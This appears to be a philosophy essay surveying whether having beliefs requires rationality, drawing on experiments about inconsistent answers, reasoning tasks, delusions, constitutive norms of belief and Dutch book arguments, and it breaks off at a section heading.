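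In the opaque order, 20.5% of participants gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% in the transparent order. The researchers then showed each person all three questions with her answers and asked if she wanted to change any. In the opaque group 23% did, compared with 10.7% in the transparent group. The odds of making a change were about seven times as high for people who had been inconsistent as for those who hadn't. Of the 83 people who made a change, 69.9% picked an answer that was responsible for a conflict. They didn't have to give a new answer, so the study shows which answers they came to distrust but not what they ended up believing.

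People can give inconsistent answers without having inconsistent beliefs. Someone may say that all ducks lay eggs, that male ducks don't, and that male ducks are ducks. She probably took "all ducks" to mean all species of duck until the second question made her think of males, and her view of ducks never changed. In the second study, each of 274 participants answered one ambiguous set like this and one set like the whale questions, both in opaque order. Afterwards they explained why they had changed or kept their answers. They could say that an answer was mistaken, for instance that they had understood the question all along and got it wrong, or they could point to the question's ambiguity, saying that they now read it differently or that each answer was right on some reading.

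| | Sets like the whale questions | Sets like the duck questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who gave inconsistent answers | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Of these, blamed their own answers | 42% | 8% |
| Of these, blamed the question | 56% | 87% |
| Of these, gave another reason | 2% | 5% |

The gap between 42% and 8% suggests that the whale questions exposed a real conflict more often than the duck questions did. Still, over half of the people who were inconsistent about whales and similar subjects blamed the question. Some may have been avoiding embarrassment, but others may have been right, because "all mammals have hair" can be read as loosely as "all ducks lay eggs". Sommer and Lombrozo's cautious estimate therefore includes only people who were inconsistent, chose to revise and blamed their own answers, which was about 22 people, or 8% of the sample.

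The study gives good evidence that people hold inconsistent beliefs about matters in which they have no emotional stake. The participants may never have thought about whales' hair before and may have made up their minds on the spot, but even a belief that is a few seconds old can be inconsistent with two others. They also had no opportunity to learn anything that would have justified a change of mind.

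The figures also bear on Worsnip's claim that people who are aware of contradictory beliefs are disposed to give one up. About 25 participants said that their own answers to questions like those about whales were inconsistent, and about 22 of them revised. The other three or so kept their answers and chose the option for people who weren't sure what to do about the inconsistency. Anyone who saw the conflict and didn't mind would have had to choose "Other", and hardly anyone did. This is what the disposition view predicts, though people taking a short online survey may also want to look sensible.

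Sommer and Lombrozo conclude that people reconcile their beliefs when the relevant ones come to mind together, and that a large stock of beliefs is otherwise normally inconsistent. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, instead explain lasting inconsistency by the storage of beliefs in separate fragments. It would be surprising if a person's beliefs about whales and about mammals belonged to different fragments, but fragmentation theories are not yet precise enough for the experiment to rule them out.

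### Cards and bank tellers

People who get the whale questions wrong have not connected their beliefs. Older experiments on reasoning seem more damaging to the conformity view, because the participants had all the information they needed in front of them.

In Peter Wason's 1966 selection task, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants see four cards showing A, B, 1 and 2, and must say which ones to turn over to test the rule "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 1 on the other." The right choice is the A and the 2, since only a card with an A and a number other than 1 would break the rule. Most people choose the A but overlook the 2, and many choose the 1, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back.

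Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told participants about Linda, a 31-year-old woman who was outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most participants thought it more probable that Linda was both a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description can't be more probable than the shorter one.

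In 1985 the philosopher Stephen Stich used findings like these to argue against the idea that believers must be rational. People who fail the tests plainly have beliefs about the cards and Linda, and psychologists describe their mistakes by saying what they believe. It seems to follow that a person can have beliefs without reasoning as logic and probability theory require.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen replied to such arguments that people's underlying ability to reason is sound, but that tiredness, haste or an overloaded memory interferes with it, as when a fluent speaker stumbles over a word. Smithies and colleagues know of no current research programme that accepts this. People make the same mistakes too regularly for them all to be slips.

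A better reply is that no current theory implies that people are wholly irrational either. Kahneman and Tversky thought we rely on rules of thumb, such as judging how probable something is by how typical it seems, but granted that these often give reasonable answers. More optimistic psychologists, including Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, point out that people do much better at the selection task when it involves catching someone breaking a social rule. Even the mistake about Linda depends on a good deal of sound thinking, since a participant who makes it has understood the description, remembered it, and seen that it suits a feminist better than a typical bank teller.

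Stich's argument therefore works against anyone who demands full coherence, but Davidson, Dennett and Lewis did not demand it. Stich himself later accepted a modest requirement, and Smithies and colleagues list his 1990 book among the works that defend one.

### Delusions

Delusions are a harder test, because a person with a delusion may keep it after everyone around him has explained what is wrong with it. In *Capgras delusion*, a patient says that an impostor has replaced someone close to him, usually his wife or another relative. In *Cotard delusion*, a patient says that she is dead. The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in the light of conflicting evidence. Smithies and colleagues set out the difficulty as three claims that can't all be true:

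1. Delusions are beliefs.
2. If delusions are beliefs, they are not even minimally rational.
3. All beliefs are at least minimally rational.

Gregory Currie rejects the claim that delusions are beliefs. On his account, the Capgras patient imagines that his wife is an impostor and mistakes this imagining for a belief. That would explain why delusions often fit poorly with the rest of what patients think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on delusion mentions a woman who said in one interview that her husband had died four years earlier and that he was a patient in the same hospital as she was. If one of these statements expressed only what she imagined, she did not have contradictory beliefs, since people can imagine things they know to be false.

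But many patients take their delusions far more seriously than anyone takes a daydream. The encyclopedia describes a man who thought he had a second head, belonging to his wife's gynaecologist. He attacked it with an axe, then tried to shoot it off, and was hospitalised with gunshot wounds. Patients also reason from their delusions. One with Cotard delusion, visiting South Africa, concluded that since it was hot and he was dead, he must be in hell. *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions* (Bortolotti, 2011) adds that people who think they are being persecuted may move house repeatedly, change jobs or break off contact with their families to protect them. Imagining things during a film or game can frighten a person too, but the effects seldom last after it ends.

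Brendan Maher accepted that delusions are beliefs but denied that they are so irrational. He thought that patients respond reasonably to very strange experiences. Most people respond emotionally to a relative's face, but Capgras patients seem not to. The man sees someone who looks exactly like his wife but feels like a stranger, and an impostor would explain that.

An impostor would explain the man's strange feeling about his wife, but so would a brain injury, which is much more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feeling is a thousand times more probable if the woman is an impostor than if she is his wife, and that before he had the feeling, she was a million times less likely to be an impostor than to be his wife. Multiplying the two ratios, as the laws of probability require, shows that she is still a thousand times less likely to be an impostor. The delusion would be a reasonable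 conclusion only if the feeling were far better evidence or impostors were far more common.

There is also evidence that the experience isn't enough to produce the delusion. Some people with damage to the front of the brain have the same reduced response to familiar faces but don't think that anyone has replaced their relatives. Many researchers therefore hold a *two-factor theory*, on which patients have both a strange experience and some fault in how they evaluate explanations. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2024), in *Revisiting Maher's One-Factor Theory of Delusion, Again*, reopened the case for a single factor, and Nie (2025), in *One-Factor versus Two-Factor Theory of Delusion*, answered that the evidence favours two. According to the encyclopedia, recent defenders of Maher's approach claim only that the patients' reasoning falls within the normal range. That is enough to reject the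 second claim in the list, because if patients reason no worse than people whose beliefs nobody questions, their delusions are as rational as beliefs have to be.

Bortolotti rejects the third claim and denies that beliefs must be rational at all. Ordinary people are hypocritical, prejudiced and superstitious, and they explain away evidence against their favourite theories. Delusions are usually more irrational, but in much the same ways. Anyone who says that delusions are too irrational to be beliefs must say the same of many ordinary beliefs or apply a double standard. In Bortolotti's view, whether a thought is a belief depends instead on whether the person *endorses* it, as people do when they report it with conviction, give reasons for it and act on it in suitable circumstances.

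Smithies and colleagues find this position unstable. Bortolotti still requires beliefs to be sensitive to evidence, to connect with other attitudes and to show in behaviour, but not every kind of sensitivity or connection can count. A state that grew stronger in response to evidence against it would be sensitive to evidence in a sense, but this would be no reason to call it a belief. If the connections have to make some sense, Bortolotti is requiring a little rationality. And if delusions differ only in degree from ordinary irrational beliefs, a standard of rationality low enough for superstitions and prejudices to count as beliefs is probably low enough for delusions too.

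Bortolotti's own evidence also supports this. Talking therapy combined with medication seems to weaken some delusions, and one patient described a four-step system she had worked out for recognising her paranoid beliefs, arguing against them and replacing them. Carolina Flores, as the encyclopedia reports, similarly argues that people with delusions have the capacity to respond to evidence against their delusions, but that factors such as their motives interfere. If that is true of most delusions, they are irrational beliefs that meet a modest standard, and the second claim is the one to give up.

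A defender of the conformity view can welcome this result, but Bortolotti has also concluded that beliefs with such faults are not exceptions in a largely rational system, whereas Davidson thought they had to be. Whether they are exceptions depends largely on which beliefs we count. We notice people's superstitions and prejudices but overlook their countless sensible beliefs about things like doors, spoons and bus stops. Even a Capgras patient, who believes that an impostor has replaced his wife, has ordinary beliefs about her, such as that she will come in through the door.

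### In-between belief

The three claims assume that a delusion either is a belief or is not. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Mad Belief?*, thinks that many delusions are neither clearly beliefs nor clearly non-beliefs.

Schwitzgebel begins with an invented woman, Daiyu, who supposedly came to believe that most pearls are white by watching the sun set over the Pacific for four seconds. She says that most pearls are black, she would never suggest pearls to a friend who wanted white jewellery, and a purple pearl would not surprise her. The only effects of her belief are that the left side of her body flushes when she is on the telephone, and that she says "seventeen" when someone asks her for a number between one and twenty. Schwitzgebel thinks it obvious that Daiyu doesn't believe that most pearls are white. In his view, to believe something is to be disposed to act, react, feel and think more or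 less as people who believe it normally do.

One could describe a series of people between Daiyu and an ordinary person who knows about pearls, each a little more normal than the one before. It would be arbitrary to pick one as the first believer. Schwitzgebel compares "believes" to "tall". If a man is five foot eleven, it may be best just to give his height, without saying whether he is tall. Likewise, if a patient says that the nurses are poisoning her and then happily eats the food they bring, we can report what she says, what she eats and how she feels. On Schwitzgebel's view, there may be no further fact about whether she really believes it.

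He thinks the same of some people without delusions. Juliet sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent, and her own research may have convinced her of it. But she is surprised when a black person says something clever, and her spontaneous reactions generally suggest that she thinks black people are less intelligent. Frank Ramsey called beliefs the maps by which we steer, and Juliet doesn't steer by the same map when she speaks about race as when she reacts spontaneously.

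Bortolotti finds the approach attractive but worries about its practical consequences. Courts and doctors may need to know whether a patient believes what she says before they can decide whether she was responsible for an action or is competent to refuse treatment. Schwitzgebel replies that these questions *should* be difficult. A doctor who learns exactly what the patient will and won't do because of her delusion knows more than one who learns only that she has the belief.

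Schwitzgebel denies that rationality is a strict condition on belief, but he keeps part of Davidson and Dennett's view. He thinks that when someone departs too far from the normal pattern, it becomes less and less clear what she believes. So a person can contradict herself more and more without reaching a point at which her beliefs suddenly vanish.

### How much rationality is enough?

The minimum level of rationality required for having beliefs can be vague, but it needs some content. Defenders of the conformity view risk making an empty claim if they say only that believers must be "rational enough" and then count every actual person as rational enough.

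Christopher Cherniak showed in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that the minimum rationality needed to have beliefs can't be full consistency. One way to check that a set of beliefs is consistent is to write out a *truth table*, with a row for every combination of true and false. Two independent claims need four rows, and each further claim doubles the number, so 138 claims need 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, roughly 5 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. Even this computer would need some 60 billion years to check the whole table, several times the age of the universe, and an ordinary person has far more than 138 beliefs.

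Programs that use quicker methods than a truth table can often check much larger sets of beliefs. But many beliefs are about *all* or *some* things of a kind, such as the belief that all mammals have hair. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can settle every question about what follows from such claims, so none can always tell whether they are consistent. If having beliefs required guaranteeing their consistency by checking all of them, nobody would have any.

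Cherniak asked for much less. If a person has certain beliefs and desires, she must do *some* of the things they make appropriate, draw *some* of the obvious useful conclusions, and remove *some* of the inconsistencies. Someone who did none of this would not have those beliefs and desires. The 22 participants who corrected themselves about whales and similar matters easily meet this standard, and so do most people with delusions.

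The weakness of Cherniak's answer is that it requires a believer to remove "some" inconsistencies, which leaves open whether removing one in a thousand is enough. Lewis thought that everyday psychology sets the minimum, because a believer must be rational enough for other people to predict and explain what she does. That gives the minimum a purpose, but makes it depend on how good those people are at predicting. A psychologist who has studied card tasks for years, for example, can predict mistakes that would baffle a neighbour.

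Bergamaschi Ganapini, in *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, argues that having beliefs requires a certain kind of rationality rather than a certain amount. Beliefs may conflict, ignore evidence and fail to affect behaviour, but when the mind detects the conflict, it must push back towards coherence or at least register some distress. The detection doesn't have to be conscious, so animals and infants can have beliefs too. Imagining doesn't require this response to conflict. A child can pretend to be an elephant and later a pirate without being bothered that the two games conflict.

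On this account, a person can restore coherence without becoming wiser. Experiments on cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of conflicting thoughts) found that children think less of a toy after an adult tells them not to play with it. Adults may dismiss unwelcome evidence and become more certain of what they already believed. Bergamaschi Ganapini counts both responses as signs of belief, because in each case the person is trying to make her attitudes fit together.

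Her test excludes some states that people call beliefs. Andrew says that if friends toast each other without making eye contact, they will have seven years of bad sex. He admits that he has no evidence for this and even that it is false, and he feels no need to change his mind. For Bergamaschi Ganapini, this is not a belief. That is plausible, since Andrew does little besides repeat a saying. The same verdict is harder to accept for a patient who concedes that her delusion is implausible and makes no effort to revise it, yet hides from her supposed persecutors. By this test, she doesn't believe that anyone is after her unless the conflict troubles her, but the belief would explain why she hides. Her case suggests that a push towards coherence is one important sign of belief among several, which is closer to Schwitzgebel's view than to the view that every belief must involve such a push.

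### From the hospital to the imaginary madman

Smithies and colleagues agree that neither the reasoning experiments nor actual delusions refute a modest requirement of rationality. They try to refute it instead with what they call the *continuity argument*, in which they proceed step by step from real patients to imaginary beings.

Smithies and colleagues begin with the differences between Capgras patients. Some are hostile to the supposed impostor, while others live with her contentedly and show no concern for the missing wife. But all of them say, with apparent sincerity, that someone has taken her place. Smithies and colleagues conclude that the patients are all disposed to feel convinced of this when they think about it, and that this disposition is enough on its own for belief.

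Next they imagine a patient with *super-Capgras delusion*. Whenever he considers the matter, he feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his wife, but this feeling has no intelligible basis in evidence and plays no sensible part in his reasoning, actions or even speech. If feeling convinced is enough for the real patients to have the belief, it should be enough for him too. They then imagine the disorder spreading to everything he thinks, and to others of his kind, which produces the species of madmen they use against Lewis. They argue that any minimum level of rationality low enough to include all real patients but high enough to exclude these beings would be ad hoc, and conclude that the concept of belief contains no such minimum.

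The gradual steps in the continuity argument can't by themselves show that belief survives. A film can fade to black so slowly that no frame is the first dark one. Schwitzgebel uses the same kind of series, between Daiyu and an ordinary believer, to argue that belief fades out. In the continuity argument, the feeling of conviction is supposed to keep belief from fading, because it stays the same while everything else is lost. The argument therefore depends on the premise that a disposition to feel convinced is enough for belief.

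This premise has some plausibility, because we usually take a person's sincere assertion to settle what she believes. Bergamaschi Ganapini cites a study across several cultures and languages in which people judged what someone believed by what the person sincerely asserted and disregarded what the person did. Smithies and colleagues also think that the premise best explains Juliet's case. She keeps saying that the races are equally intelligent, and the obvious explanation is that she believes it. If her other reactions don't match, she also has beliefs that conflict with this one.

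But a feeling that something is true may not be a reliable sign of belief. Bergamaschi Ganapini draws on Neil Levy, who argues that people who sincerely assert something and fail to act on it often mistakenly believe that they believe it. She also cites Richard Dub's suggestion that an unusually powerful feeling can lead a patient to accept and assert a claim without believing it. Smithies and colleagues might answer that these people have the belief simply because they feel convinced, but then they would be assuming the premise instead of supporting it.

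Moving from real patients to the imaginary one also removes the evidence that made the premise attractive. We think that Capgras patients are convinced because they bring up the impostor when someone asks about their wives, repeat the claim from one day to the next and sometimes argue for it. These are small pieces of rational behaviour. The super-Capgras patient does none of this, so he lacks everything that gave us a reason to call the real patients' delusions beliefs, apart from a feeling that we have to stipulate.

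Suppose this man feels convinced that the woman in front of him is his wife and, at the same moment, feels convinced that she is not. If the feeling is enough for belief, he consciously believes both, and Smithies and colleagues could accept this, since they set no limit on how irrational a believer can be. But it is hard to imagine what feeling convinced that she is his wife would be like if he could at the same time feel just as convinced that she isn't. If conviction about a claim rules out conviction about its negation, then even the imaginary madman meets one coherence requirement, and feeling convinced itself involves a little rationality.

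## Can a rule be part of what belief is if believers break it?

People with delusions, and people who contradict themselves about whales, make it hard to say how rational a believer has to be. Defenders of the norm view needn't settle this, because they think a state can be a belief however badly it fits with the rest of a person's mind, as long as certain rules apply to it. But they have to explain how a rule can be part of the nature of belief when believers can break it, and why breaking it matters.

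### Belief and getting things right

Nadia might believe that the corner shop is open, assume it for the sake of argument, or imagine it while making up a story. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) say that in all three cases she *accepts* the claim, meaning that she treats it as true in some way. They doubt that belief is distinguished by its effect on behaviour, because someone who assumes that the shop is open is also disposed to act as if it were. They think belief differs in its relation to truth. If the shop is shut, Nadia's belief is mistaken, but her assumption may still have been useful and her story may still be a good one.

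In 1970 Bernard Williams put this by saying that beliefs aim at truth, and he used the idea to explain why nobody can believe something just by deciding to. Velleman at first took the idea almost literally. He thought that to believe a claim is to accept it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. But people form many beliefs without aiming at anything, as when Nadia sees a light in the shop window and believes that it is on. One can stretch "aim" to cover any mental process that tracks the truth, whether or not the person intends it to. Shah objected that how a process works doesn't settle how its results *ought* to turn out, and Velleman came to agree.

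Shah and Velleman hold that the concept of belief includes both a process and a standard. The process is that evidence and reasoning regulate beliefs to some extent, and the standard is that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. They argue for the standard from the way people deliberate. When a president announces that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction, a listener may wonder, "Should I believe that?" This question immediately gives way to the question of whether it is true. "Should I assume that?" doesn't, because a false assumption can still serve the purposes of an argument.

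The influence of evidence on belief can't explain this by itself. If belief requires only that evidence have some influence, the listener could also consider whether the belief would be comforting. If it requires that only evidence have influence, wishful thinking could never produce a belief, and it plainly does. Shah and Velleman conclude that anyone who asks whether to believe something is already applying the standard of truth, because that standard is part of the concept of belief. People who drift into wishful thinking don't apply it because they never ask whether to believe.

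*Constitutivism about epistemic normativity* objects that such arguments rely on an implausible link between accepting a norm and being motivated by it. People who accept that they ought to keep a promise still consider whether keeping it would be bad for them. If truth is a norm like any other, accepting it shouldn't be enough to stop people from considering anything else when they decide what to believe. The way people deliberate is good evidence that truth has a special role in belief, but weaker evidence that it has this role as a rule.

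Ralph Wedgwood also holds that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Fassio (2011) quotes his explanation that someone in a correct mental state has got things "right" and that the state is "appropriate". Wedgwood needs this explanation because if "correct" only meant "true", the standard would be the trivial claim that true beliefs are true.

### Chess and the heart

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* credits Wedgwood with comparing the norm of truth to the rules of a game. Part of what makes a game chess is that its rules apply to anyone who plays, including a player who moves her rook diagonally. Wedgwood needs this kind of comparison because it yields an "ought" that applies to people who ignore it.

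But people invented chess and can stop playing it. Schnurr (2017), in *The Unruly Mind*, points out that the usual models for the norm view, such as tennis serves and promises, are social practices. A footballer is offside partly because of where he stands and partly because of the rules, whereas water boils only because of its physical condition. Schnurr finds it more appealing to think of belief as like boiling.

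Belief is more like a heart, since nobody invented it and nobody can give it up. A heart has the function of pumping blood, and it is still a heart when it fails. Papineau (2013) understands belief this way in *There Are No Norms of Belief*. Each desire has the function of producing a particular result, such as getting food. Beliefs have the function of carrying information about our surroundings, which helps us select actions that will satisfy whichever desires are active. On this view, a false belief is still a belief, though it fails at its function. But Papineau denies that functions imply anything about what people ought to do. Certain hormones have the function of making us aggressive when we compete, yet it doesn't follow that we ought to be aggressive.

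The comparison with the heart therefore suits Papineau, who wants to explain how beliefs can go wrong without appealing to rules. It would also have suited Velleman's stretched notion of an aim. But it doesn't help Wedgwood, who needs the "ought". The norm view requires a rule that has authority over people, as the rules of chess have over players, but that applies whether or not they agreed to it. Neither the heart nor chess provides an example of such a rule.

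Hanson (2024), in *How and When to be a Constitutivist*, describes a constitutive norm as one that people break by doing an activity *badly*, and argues that the norms governing belief are like this. In chess, leaving a queen undefended fits this description better than moving a rook diagonally does. Someone who keeps breaking the rules is no longer playing chess, but a terrible player still is, however many queens she loses. Comparing the norms of belief to those of playing chess well, rather than to the rules of the game, makes it easier to see how a person could have any number of false or conflicting beliefs.

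### From truth to consistency

If a belief is correct only when it is true, a rule against inconsistency follows quickly:

1. The members of an inconsistent set of beliefs can't all be true together.
2. So at least one of them is false.
3. A false belief is incorrect.
4. So anyone with inconsistent beliefs has at least one incorrect belief, whatever the world is like.

This explains why inconsistency seems worse than ordinary error, which a person usually has to look at the world to discover.

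Closure is harder to derive. *Rationality, Shmationality* (Leffler 2024) describes how one might try. An inference from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q" never leads from truths to a falsehood, so a person who aims at the truth should draw the conclusion. Nadia's brother has two beliefs that imply the shop is shut, but he has no opinion on whether it is. If both beliefs are true, he has missed a truth but believed nothing false. We could fault him only by a standard on which people ought to believe whatever is true, and Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi pointed out that this would require everyone to be omniscient.

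Whiting's *Should I believe the truth* avoids this by turning the requirement into a permission. It is correct to move a rook horizontally, but a player doesn't have to. Likewise, a person *may* believe a claim if and only if it is true. Inconsistent beliefs still guarantee a violation, since at least one of them must be false. But the brother has done nothing wrong, because he isn't required to believe every truth. So the most defensible version of the truth standard supports consistency but not closure.

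The derivation also gives no general reason to prefer consistent beliefs to inconsistent ones. Fogal's *When Things Fail to Fit Together* discusses a pair of brothers from Worsnip's book. Tom, like Ali, believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but that he himself can't. His brother Tim also believes that he is Superman, and concludes that he can fly. Tim is wrong about both who he is and whether he can fly, while Tom is wrong only about who he is. So if all that matters is avoiding falsehood, Tom is doing better, even though his beliefs are inconsistent and Tim's are not.

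Becoming consistent needn't even remove an error. Suppose Nadia's only false belief of the three is that the shop is open. If she resolves the conflict by giving up her true belief about the closing time, she will be consistent but still have the false belief. Consistent people can also have more false beliefs than inconsistent ones. An author who believes every claim in her carefully checked book, and also believes that it contains a mistake somewhere, is inconsistent but may have only one false belief, while a consistent conspiracy theorist may have hundreds.

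To say which of two people is closer to the truth overall, we need to measure how incorrect a whole set of beliefs is. Wedgwood, in *Measuring Beliefs' Incorrectness*, argues that the measure must at least give the size of the differences between sets, not just their ranking. Accuracy arguments about credences also start from measures of this kind. But an inconsistent set can be less incorrect than a consistent one on such a measure.

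### Is there any reason to be consistent?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny asks whether people have any reason to be coherent *as such*, apart from their reasons for particular beliefs. According to Daoust (2020), he answers that there is no reason to be consistent, because what matters in forming beliefs is getting to the truth. On this view, Nadia has a reason to give up her belief that the shop is open, since the sign and her watch count against it. If she follows the evidence about each claim, she will end up consistent. She has no separate reason to be consistent that she could satisfy by dropping some other belief instead.

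Kolodny also tries to explain why so many people think consistency is a separate demand. If he is right, they have correctly noticed that an inconsistent person must have gone wrong somewhere, and have mistaken this for a demand to be consistent. Deriving consistency from truth fits this explanation well, since it makes inconsistency a sure sign of error and nothing more. According to Daoust, Broome is convinced that people ought to satisfy coherence requirements but can't find a satisfactory argument for this.

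Defenders of the norm view can accept part of this. They can say that Nadia ought not to have inconsistent beliefs *because* she ought not to have false ones, just as a driver ought not to set off with an empty tank because she ought to arrive. The rule is then derivative but still real. But defenders who say this give up the idea that conflicting beliefs are wrong in some way beyond the falsehood that one of them must contain, and they make the rule depend on whether people ought to avoid false beliefs.

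### Are there any norms of belief?

Papineau denies that people always ought to believe what is true. He agrees that true beliefs are often valuable. Doctors have a moral duty to find out how to cure diseases, and Papineau himself would like to know when Tottenham Hotspur are playing. But he thinks the value in such cases is always moral, personal or aesthetic, and that belief adds no value of its own. If someone has a false opinion about the kings of ancient Assyria, or about the number of blades of grass on Papineau's lawn, and nothing will ever depend on it, he sees nothing wrong with that. He even thinks a false belief can be good, as when John has an untreatable cancer but feels healthy, doesn't take the test, and lives happily believing he is well.

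We would still call John's belief unjustified. Papineau compares this with calling a chess move the "best" one available. Suppose you don't care whether you win, and winning would badly upset your opponent. Saving your queen may be the best move, but it doesn't follow that you ought to do it. When we use words like "best" and "unjustified", we take for granted that a certain aim is worth pursuing, even though sometimes it isn't.

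In *Epistemic Teleology*, Wedgwood explores the idea that believing what is true has a distinct kind of value. Papineau asks how anyone could weigh this value against others. There is no sensible way to say how bad John's error would have to be to outweigh the distress of knowing, and Papineau takes that as a reason to doubt that the special value exists. One can reply that no weighing is needed, because John's decision to avoid the test is an action and the standard of truth applies only to his belief. But then the standard can't help him decide what to do, which is close to what Papineau suspected.

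Papineau also presents defenders of the norm view with a dilemma. They may mean only that a norm of truth *applies* to every believer. But it could apply for moral or personal reasons, so they have yet to show that it comes from the nature of belief. Alternatively, they may mean that nobody counts as a believer unless they are sensitive to the norm. But that is a claim about how believers behave, which doesn't settle how they ought to behave. To illustrate, he imagines a community of *schmelievers*. They form states in response to perception, and these states track the truth and guide action, but schmelievers recognise no general requirement that the states be true. Papineau thinks they do no wrong by being mistaken when nothing of value is at stake.

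His argument extends to consistency. Suppose somebody believes that the left half of a lawn has an even number of blades of grass, that the right half does too, and that the whole lawn has an odd number. Two even numbers can't add up to an odd one, so at least one of these beliefs is false. If false beliefs about the lawn are harmless, so is this inconsistency. Many people will still feel that something is wrong with it, and that the person ought to change her mind once she notices. Papineau could explain this feeling by comparing it to a reflex. He grants that humans may be unable to ignore the evidence they have, because they evolved to form beliefs in a way that usually helps them act successfully. They also evolved to blink when something flies towards their eyes. If you could win a bet by not blinking, you would blink anyway, but nobody would say that you ought to.

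This is also a serious challenge to the disposition view. Even if every believer tends to drop one of two contradictory beliefs, that tendency doesn't by itself make dropping one right.

Another objection is that a rule to believe only truths can't guide anyone. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue that to apply such a rule to the claim that the shop is open, Nadia must first decide whether it is open, and by then she has a belief. Papineau rejects norms of belief but thinks this objection fails. Someone who wants to avoid error can follow more specific advice, such as believing a claim only if her informants are experts. She can check whether they are before she makes up her mind. Consistency is useful in the same way because Nadia can discover that her beliefs conflict without knowing which is false, although she then needs evidence to choose between them.

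### Why be a believer?

Even if a rule against inconsistency is part of what belief is, Nadia might tell her critics that she doesn't care to be a believer. David Enoch made this kind of reply famous in 2006, arguing against philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard who try to derive the requirements of morality and practical reason from what it is to be an agent. Enoch imagines a *schmagent*, who is very like an agent but lacks the aim these philosophers consider essential to agency. If they tell the schmagent that he isn't really acting, he can ask why he should want to act. Similarly, the rules of chess don't give someone a reason to move a bishop diagonally if they have no reason to play chess.

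Enoch remarked that norms for belief won't come from the nature of belief either, for similar reasons. Flowerree develops this remark in *Epistemic Schmagency?*. A blunt knife is a bad knife, but someone who uses it only for butter has no reason to sharpen it. Likewise, a false belief may be a bad example of a belief without giving anyone a reason to give it up. In Flowerree's main case, Alex reads that people who overestimate themselves are happier and more successful, and decides to become a schmeliever whose opinions about herself follow a norm of optimism. She may be making a mistake, but we understand her if she asks why she should have beliefs about herself instead, and we can't answer just by repeating that beliefs are supposed to be true.

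One response is that people are already believers, so the rules bind them whether or not they have a reason to be believers. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* defends a similar claim about agents. Flowerree gives the example of a woman who finds herself driving and can't think why. She still ought to keep to the correct side of the road, but the obvious reason is that she might otherwise kill somebody, which has little to do with the nature of driving. In another of Flowerree's examples, Sam has paranoid thoughts that the postal service is spying on him. The more paranoid such thoughts are, the better they are as examples of their kind. Even if Sam can't stop having them, he has no reason to make them more paranoid.

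A better response is that anything that deliberates has to have beliefs. A chess player can stop playing to ask whether the game is worth playing, but Alex can't stop believing to decide whether to become a schmeliever, because she has to consider what would happen if she became one, and she wants to be right about it. Although Sam can use his other beliefs to judge his paranoia, nobody can judge believing itself without using beliefs. Flowerree concludes that the norms come from agency. An agent has to represent the world as it is in order to set out to change it, and her beliefs are part of her actions as paint is part of a painting.

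Enoch would answer that being unable to avoid an activity is no reason to do it properly. This seems right as far as it goes. If Alex can't coherently ask why she should be a believer, that doesn't give her a reason to believe properly. Grajner (2026), in *The Source of Epistemic Normativity*, faults other accounts in the Kantian tradition for failing to base the norms on something valuable in itself. He bases them on the identities under which people value themselves, and ultimately on the value of humanity. That would supply a reason, but not one that comes from the nature of belief.

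Leffler doubts that deliberation is unavoidable. He imagines a "shmeliberator", who reasons to arrive at useful states, whether or not they are true. But she would probably still need some beliefs, because she has to know which states are useful, and if she is wrong about that, she fails by her own standard. If she accepts both that optimism will help her and that it won't, she can't decide whether to cultivate it.

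The reply from deliberation therefore defends only part of the rule. The shmeliberator needs consistency among the beliefs she reasons from, but not among others, such as her views about the lawn. Leffler makes a similar point about the rule that people should take the necessary means to their ends. A creature that followed that rule except at two in the morning on Tuesdays would hardly differ from us. The consistency that deliberation requires depends on what the deliberator is trying to do, so this defence relies on the needs of agents and belongs with the agency view.

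## Can coherence be derived from what a rational agent needs?

A deliberator needs at least the beliefs she reasons from to be consistent. Decision theorists have tried to prove the much stronger claim that every agent's credences ought to obey the laws of probability. Their best-known arguments are based on avoiding losing money, being no further from the truth than necessary, and having sensible preferences.

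### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose Nadia has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. A bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and another that pays £1 if it doesn't. If her credences set the prices she is willing to pay, she buys each ticket for 60p. Exactly one of them will pay, so she spends £1.20 to get £1 and loses 20p whatever the weather. The two tickets form a Dutch book, which the bookmaker can put together without knowing anything about rain. If her credences were both 0.4, he would instead buy the two tickets from her for 80p, and she would have to pay out £1.

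The same trick works on her credences about the corner shop. With a credence of 0.9 in each of her three inconsistent claims, she would pay £2.70 for three tickets but get back at most £2, because at most two of the claims can be true. She could have a credence of 0.6 in each without breaking any law of probability, and then she would pay £1.80 and might come out ahead.

Coherent credences protect her from all such schemes. If she buys or sells tickets at prices equal to her coherent credences, she expects to break even on average on each ticket, and therefore on any collection of them. Her average result couldn't be zero if she lost in every case, so nobody can guarantee that she will lose.

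According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the argument goes back to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability", where he mentions the danger of a Dutch book only in passing. Philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show by it. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed the argument in the 1930s.

### Does the money matter?

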